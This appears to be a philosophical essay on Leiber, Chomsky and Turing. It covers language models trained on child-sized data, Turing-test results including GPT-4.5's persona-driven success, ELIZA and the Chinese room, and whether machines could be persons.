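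Universal grammar is Chomsky's name for the theory of the genetic part of the language faculty. Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, suggested viewing it as a mapping from the data a child receives to the internal state she reaches. But a grammar specifies which structures belong to a language, not the steps a speaker takes to produce them. A correct grammar would therefore not prove that the brain runs its rules.

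Wittgenstein's and Chomsky's views of language are hard to combine. Wittgenstein thought that the many activities we call language have only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family, and need no hidden unity. A letter in Inference quotes Chomsky dismissing this view on the grounds that "bits of evidence" are by nature fragmentary and show only family resemblances. Chomsky looked for the unity in the grammar that lies behind the evidence. The two would also have explained differently how the pupil comes to agree with others. Wittgenstein pointed to training and people's shared natural reactions, whereas Chomsky explains such agreement by a specific inborn structure.

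### Leiber's Chomsky and Turing's child

Leiber defended Chomsky for most of his career. According to a review of his 1975 book, *Noam Chomsky*, Leiber thought most critics went wrong by separating Chomsky's philosophical theses from his technical results in linguistics. He wrote about Chomsky's debt to earlier rationalists in *"Cartesian" Linguistics?* (1988), later reprinted in the collection *The Chomskyan Turn*. When a critic of Chomsky cited Wittgenstein in support, Leiber replied in 1999 that Wittgenstein sharply disagreed with the critic.

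The tenth chapter of the 1991 book, "The Linguistic Turn: The Child Program", is 18 pages long. Proudfoot and Copeland cite its first page for the claim that Wittgenstein showed how inadequate any naive account of language acquisition is. The short notice on PhilArchive, *An Invitation to Cognitive Science [Book Review]*, mentions only "a bit of Chomskian linguistics". The chapter's subtitle echoes Turing's phrase "child programme", but neither review describes any connection Leiber made between Chomsky's child and Turing's.

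Turing's child machine is certainly different from Chomsky's child, who is born with part of the grammar. In 1950 Turing suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, engineers could build a simple child machine and educate it with rewards and punishments. He compared its education with Helen Keller's, and worried that other children would make fun of it at school. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets, although he also considered building a complete system of logic into the machine.

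This disagreement can be tested by experiment. If a general learning machine could acquire English from about as much speech as a child hears, Chomsky's argument would lose its main support. Papert made an early attempt at this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, where he used Rosenblatt's perceptron to challenge Chomsky. A researcher can fully describe a perceptron's initial state, unlike a baby's.

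### Language models with a child's share of words

Language models are much better learners than perceptrons. These networks start without any rules of grammar and learn to predict words in text. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, and it chose the grammatical one more than 90% of the time in every category. But large models learn from trillions of words. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million. At that rate, a child would need 100,000 years to hear a trillion.

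Yang and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them from transcribed speech. They removed sentences that bear directly on the constructions in the test, so these models had only indirect evidence. The test has 500 sentence pairs for each of nine sentence types, which fall into four groups. A model is right when it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The models in the last column were trained on unfiltered text.

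| Construction | Example of a sentence to reject | 10m words | 30m | 50m | 100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Limits on "who" and "what" questions | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| "Wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 |

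The last two rows count against the idea that rules like these can't be learned without an inborn grammar. But on yes/no questions, which are Chomsky's example, the transformers did barely better than guessing, and more text didn't help. Keeping the direct examples in the training text made almost no difference. Even the small lead over chance may not come from learning structure, since a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 60.7% on the questions after training on ten million words.

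This failure doesn't show that children have an innate grammar, because the models may lack something else. Yang and colleagues tried three ways to help them learn: practice on nested brackets, attention guided by the structure of parsed sentences, and a short memory that lengthened during training, as a child's does. These changes improved the models' grammar in general, but the results on the four constructions were mixed. Building in a preference for structure was not enough to make the models learn as efficiently as children.

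Bazin and colleagues also leave the question open, concluding that results from language models neither refute nor prove the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They reviewed the BabyLM challenge, a contest begun in 2023 to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, along with related studies. The best models scored 81% under the smaller limit and 86% under the larger on BLiMP, a broad test of English grammar on which individual people score about 90%. In one of the studies, models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to form questions by the structural rule.

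They also doubt that the comparison with children is fair. Many models go through their text up to ten times, and only about 10% of one winning entry's training data was child-directed speech. In one comparison, models did equally well on BLiMP whether they had learned from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, which suggests that they don't learn as children do. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) contrasts today's models with the child machines Turing imagined, which people would raise like human children.

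Chomsky's older writings contain two replies to experiments of this kind. He told Papert that writing a program that treats sentences as hierarchies proves little, because someone else can write one that treats them as strings of words. A theory still has to explain why children always choose the hierarchy. The small models' trouble with questions gives this reply some support. In 2007 he added that a grammar generates structures, and that strings of words are of little interest in themselves. A model could therefore rank every pair of sentences correctly and still have the structures wrong.

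The same 2007 article makes universal grammar very hard to refute. Chomsky wrote that if children turn out to learn language through some combination of general-purpose mechanisms, then that combination is the language acquisition device. No language model could count against universal grammar in this sense. The experiments bear on his stronger claim of 1980, that the initial state contains something specific to language. So far they have weakened the argument for that claim in the case of "wanna" but not in the case of "Is the man who is tall sad?"

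A machine that learned English grammar from 50 million words might still not use the language as people do. Carchidi (2024) traces what Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use back to Descartes. Part of this creativity is that no stimulus determines what a person will say next. Descartes thought this kind of speech distinguished people from machines, and he used conversation as his test for another mind.

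## Can a machine think, and can it be a person?

Descartes expected every machine to fail his conversation test, while Turing thought some machine would one day pass a very similar one, the imitation game of 1950. Hauser (1993) notes in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that Leiber pointed out the similarity between the two tests in his 1991 book.

Turing's game begins with a man and a woman answering typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to decide which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A computer then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He allows questions on almost any subject, so a machine can't succeed with one narrow skill.

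### Thinking like the person you imitate

Turing declined to define thinking, though readers often take the imitation game for a behaviourist definition, on which anything that talks like a thinker is a thinker. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said the most he could offer was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

The game also contains a counterexample to the behaviourist principle, as Proudfoot and Copeland point out. A man who convinces every interrogator that he is a woman is still a man, so something that talks exactly like a thinker need not be one.

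Leiber suggests a different rationale on page 110. The man succeeds only because he manages to think like a woman. In the same way, a machine that passes as human must be able to think like a human being, and so must be able to think. Conversation can then be evidence of thinking without being what thinking consists in. Proudfoot and Copeland, who reject much else in the book, consider this the most satisfying explanation yet of why Turing began with a man and a woman.

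In *Turing Test*, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman suggest a rival explanation, that Turing brought in the woman to make the comparison fair. Neither the man nor the machine is a woman, so the interrogator judges two impostors at the same task.

Leiber's principle is also less secure than it looks. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks about hair, and the man answers that his is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. To say this, he has to know something about women's hairstyles and guess what the interrogator will believe, but he needn't think as a woman does. He certainly has to think, but we already knew that he does because he is human. With a machine, the dispute is about whether any thinking produces the answers, and the man's success can't settle it.

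Proudfoot and Copeland add that Leiber's rationale revives an old argument about other minds, the argument from analogy. A woman who burns her hand feels pain and cries out, so when she hears someone else cry out, she infers that he is in pain too. This argument belongs to what Leiber calls the old paradigm, in which each soul knows only itself directly. His own rationale has the same form, since it infers hidden thinking from outward talk. He even holds that a person must use the Turing test to decide whether other human beings think (p. 116).

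Passing a test of conversation is too strong a requirement for thinking. As Hauser observes, we say that a dog wants to go out, though no dog could pass such a test. Turing treated passing as enough to show thinking, but not as necessary for it. Leiber must also treat it as unnecessary, because one of the candidates for personhood in his 1985 dialogue is a chimpanzee.

Proudfoot's later paper, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), rejects the inference as a reading of Turing. It starts from Turing's 1948 report, which describes an earlier version of the game in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or someone working through a chess program on paper, and tries to tell which. In the same passage, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we see it in something depends partly on our own state of mind and training.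 On Proudfoot's reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, much as a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions.

This fits the 1948 report well, but it would be of little use to Leiber. Turing also wrote there that one man might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not. Whether a machine is a person should hardly depend on whether the people judging it know those rules. If Leiber is to argue from a machine's conversation to its personhood, he needs thinking to be a fact about the machine.

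### ELIZA and the Chinese room

The best-known counterexample to Leiber's principle is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. The program played a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in what the user typed and building a question around it, so a remark about a mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. Some users believed it understood them. A later program, PARRY, imitated a paranoid patient well enough that psychiatrists couldn't reliably tell it from real ones. Proudfoot and Copeland note that if such programs are good counterexamples, they count against the argument from analogy as much as against the test.

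The philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that holds a stored reply for every possible conversation and simply looks it up. Suppose an interrogator had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn. After ten turns there would be

1,000^10 = 10^30

possible conversations, each needing its own entry. Turing's remarks in 1952 suggest an answer to this, which Proudfoot takes from Copeland: nobody could build a large enough store, and if somebody did, the machine would take years to reply.

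Leiber (1995), in *On Turing's Turing test and why the matter matters*, similarly treats the test as requiring a machine to pass actually, reliably and in real time. This excludes ELIZA, which isn't reliable, and Block's machine, which is only hypothetical. Leiber also uses the requirement against Searle's Chinese room, the most famous objection to the idea that a computer could understand anything by running a program.

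Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, and he passes back characters that make perfect sense to Chinese readers, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running those rules as a program wouldn't understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. He was writing about Roger Schank's programs for answering questions about stories, but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he thought the details of the program made no difference.

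Answering in real time is a problem for the man in the room. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. It does about two arithmetical operations with each of them to produce one word or part of a word, or about 810 billion operations in all. If he did one operation a second, without sleep, he would need more than 25,000 years to produce the first word.

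Hauser rightly argues that a merely imaginable counterexample refutes a definition, which has to cover every possible case, but not an empirical test, just as the possibility of a freak reading doesn't discredit thermometers. He also doubts that we know what the man in Searle's Chinese room would experience. When critics replied that the whole system of man and rule book might understand Chinese, Searle said that the man could memorise the rules and still understand nothing. Hauser thinks a person who could do that and converse fluently would be so unlike us that he might well feel he understood the language.

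But Searle's main target was the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding, and pointing out that the room is slow doesn't defend that claim. The man and the computer carry out the same steps, so if understanding depends only on the steps, the slow room understands too. Leiber can't easily reply that slowness makes the difference, since in 1991 he told his readers that they are Turing machines "in principle", however long the tape would take. He can consistently say that speed matters to the evidence and not to the computation. In that case the Chinese room doesn't undermine the Turing test as evidence, but Searle's question about what understanding consists in is still open.

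### Language models play the game

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that Turing's imitation game was not meant to be played, and compares the practical tests of recent decades to killing real cats in the name of Schrödinger's imaginary one. Leiber can't treat the game as only a thought experiment, because he asks that a machine actually pass it.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a Turing test in 2025. Their interrogators were students and people recruited online. Each held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would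 give 50%.

| System | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human much more often than they chose the real human. Turing had predicted only that, by about 2000, average interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. Jones and Bergen didn't run the game between a man and a woman, which was Turing's original yardstick, but a machine that is judged human more often than real people are would probably have met it.

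This success was actual, happened in real time, and was reliable over many five-minute conversations with ordinary people. By Leiber's standard, GPT-4.5 can therefore think like a human being, but the other results make that hard to accept as it stands. GPT-4.5's score halved when the experimenters removed its persona, though its abilities were the same. GPT-4o, which could explain a proof or translate a poem, did no better than a keyword program from the 1960s. The scores depend on how human a machine seems, and being too helpful or knowing too much can make it seem less human.

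The work language models do is better evidence that they think. By 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, they could write computer programs and pass exams for graduate schools, law and other professions. We can see that a model has solved a problem without mistaking it for a person. This evidence also doesn't require the model to think *like* a human, which is doubtful because models need so many more words than a child to learn a language.

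Wittgenstein would not have accepted any of these results. He held that we say "it thinks" only of human beings and what resembles them, and by resemblance he meant faces, gestures and a life of doing things, not merely answers on a screen. Proudfoot and Copeland explain how, on his view, the question of whether machines can think can still seem to make sense. Children talk about a doll's thoughts after pretending that it is like a person. They suggest that Turing's talk of sending a child machine to school invites us into a similar game of make-believe, in which the question sounds like an ordinary factual one.

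This may be right about how people used the word in the 1940s, but Wittgenstein appealed to ordinary use, which changes. Hauser points out that people say literally that a computer recognises a command, and can distinguish this from joking that it hates them. Wittgenstein's point has more force against calling a machine hurt or hopeful, because we rely much more on a face and a body to judge those states.

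### A chimpanzee and a computer

Six years before the book, Leiber (1985) raised the moral question in *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?*, a dialogue written as a United Nations hearing. The speakers argue over whether a chimpanzee and an artificial intelligence, the only ones left on a space station due for destruction, have a right to live. Pagan Book Reviews' *Can Animals and Machines Be Persons?* reports that Leiber argues both sides well and favours neither, so a speech in the dialogue does not necessarily express his own opinion.

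In the introduction, which is in his own voice, Leiber defines a person as "an entity that thinks and feels and acts, that counts and is accountable". Human beings are usually persons, but a brain-dead human might not be one, and there may be persons who aren't human.

Leiber says in his introduction that he will presume, "at least initially", that counting morally and being accountable go naturally with a life of thought and feeling. The philosopher Lesley McLean has reported that he separated moral standing from having a mind. That is wrong about Leiber's own starting point, though one of the speakers may well separate the two later.

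Hauser credits the dialogue with an argument about other minds. Some of Searle's defenders say we can be sure that other people have minds, because their brains are like ours, but not that computers do. The reply in the dialogue is "We can't write solipsism species-wide." Solipsism is doubt about whether anyone else has a mind. Each of us has direct access only to our own mind, so the doubt applies to other people as much as to chimpanzees and computers. It is therefore unfair to accept behaviour as evidence of a mind in humans but demand further proof from everything else.

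The argument succeeds against anyone who rejects behaviour as evidence only when a machine produces it. It doesn't show that the evidence is equally good in every case. Other people resemble me in their nerves, ancestry and childhoods as well as in what they say. A chimpanzee shares much of this, while a computer shares very little. The evidence that the chimpanzee has feelings is therefore stronger, even though the computer would be far better at conversation.

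### From the book to personhood

Leiber's works from 1985 to 1995 suggest a route from the computational view of mind to the personhood of machines. The following is a reconstruction from several of them, not an argument he set out in these words:

1. Other materials could do whatever a human brain does.
2. A machine that converses like a human being, reliably and in real time, thinks.
3. Refusing to count such a machine just because it is a machine is prejudice.
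4. Whatever thinks, feels and can answer for its actions is a person, so the machine is a person.

The claim about materials is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the mind being a Turing machine. But it is about what people could build. Even if silicon could do everything nerve cells do, a machine built to converse might do only part of it.

It is also fairly plausible that conversation shows thought, if the conversation is long and searching enough. But thinking may take too little to matter morally. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, Hauser (1993) argues that calculating is a kind of thinking and that his calculator therefore thinks, yet no one supposes that throwing the calculator away wrongs it. He means only that it does one of the many things we call thinking, not that it is conscious.

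So the machine also has to feel, and nothing in the first three steps shows that it does. Turing didn't try to show it. When critics objected that a machine might lack consciousness, he answered that we don't demand proof of it from one another and instead observe a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Saygin and colleagues note that he found something mysterious about consciousness but saw no need to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines think. This is a reasonable answer for a test of thinking, but Leiber's definition of a person also requires feeling, so the mystery still matters there. As Harnad notes in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, explaining everything that thinkers can do would seem to explain thinking, but for us it also feels like something to think.

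Leiber could answer that feeling is one of the things a brain does. In *Conscience and Commissurotomy*, Leiber (1993) accuses the philosopher Roland Puccetti of confusing parts of the brain with the functions they serve. Newborns who lose the left hemisphere develop language and consciousness in the right one, though elderly patients generally don't. Consciousness therefore isn't tied to one particular piece of tissue. Leiber sides with Daniel Dennett, who explains consciousness entirely by what the brain's processes do. If Dennett is right, a machine that carried out all the relevant processes would feel. But the right hemisphere is made of the same living cells as the left, so the surgical cases are only weak evidence about whether a silicon machine could feel.

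A language model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence that it has any. When a child who has never read a book says that her tooth hurts, pain is the obvious explanation. A model has learned from an enormous number of sentences describing people's pains, and it could produce such a sentence whether or not it felt anything. Passing the imitation game is therefore much stronger evidence that a machine thinks than that it feels.

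The dialogue supports the charge of prejudice with a parallel to women, whom many cultures did not count as people until recently. But the men who refused to count them ignored overwhelming evidence that women think and feel, whereas someone who doubts that a computer feels may simply be waiting for evidence. It would be prejudice to decide beforehand that no evidence could be enough.

If Leiber's definition requires everything it lists, including accountability, the chimpanzee fails it, because it can suffer but nobody would put it on trial. A conversational machine could at least give reasons for what it did, but it is less clear whom we would hold accountable, since a thousand computers can run the same program at once. In one speech from the dialogue, quoted in Pagan Book Reviews, even an animal is a collective of living cells that we count as one because it behaves as one. By that standard,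 the individual might be the program, the computer or a single conversation, depending on which keeps its memories and acts on them.

In Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, a mind is transferred to a new body, and the reader takes the patient to be the person whose mind it was. If the station's computer could send its memories and program to Earth in the same way, blowing up the station might not kill it, but the chimpanzee would certainly die. The novel doesn't raise the hardest question, whether the patient still feels, because the new body has a living human brain.

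In *Can machines be people*, Robert Sparrow proposes testing the case for machine persons by asking whether it could ever be reasonable to feel torn between saving a person's life and saving a machine. He thinks good arguments on paper aren't enough, and that we should imagine someone asserting the machine's claim with the face and manner we would expect of a person who meant it. He suspects this makes the case much harder to prove. The test is useful against arguments that nobody would act on, but it can mislead, because the people who once denied that women counted would also have found the opposite claim hard to take seriously.
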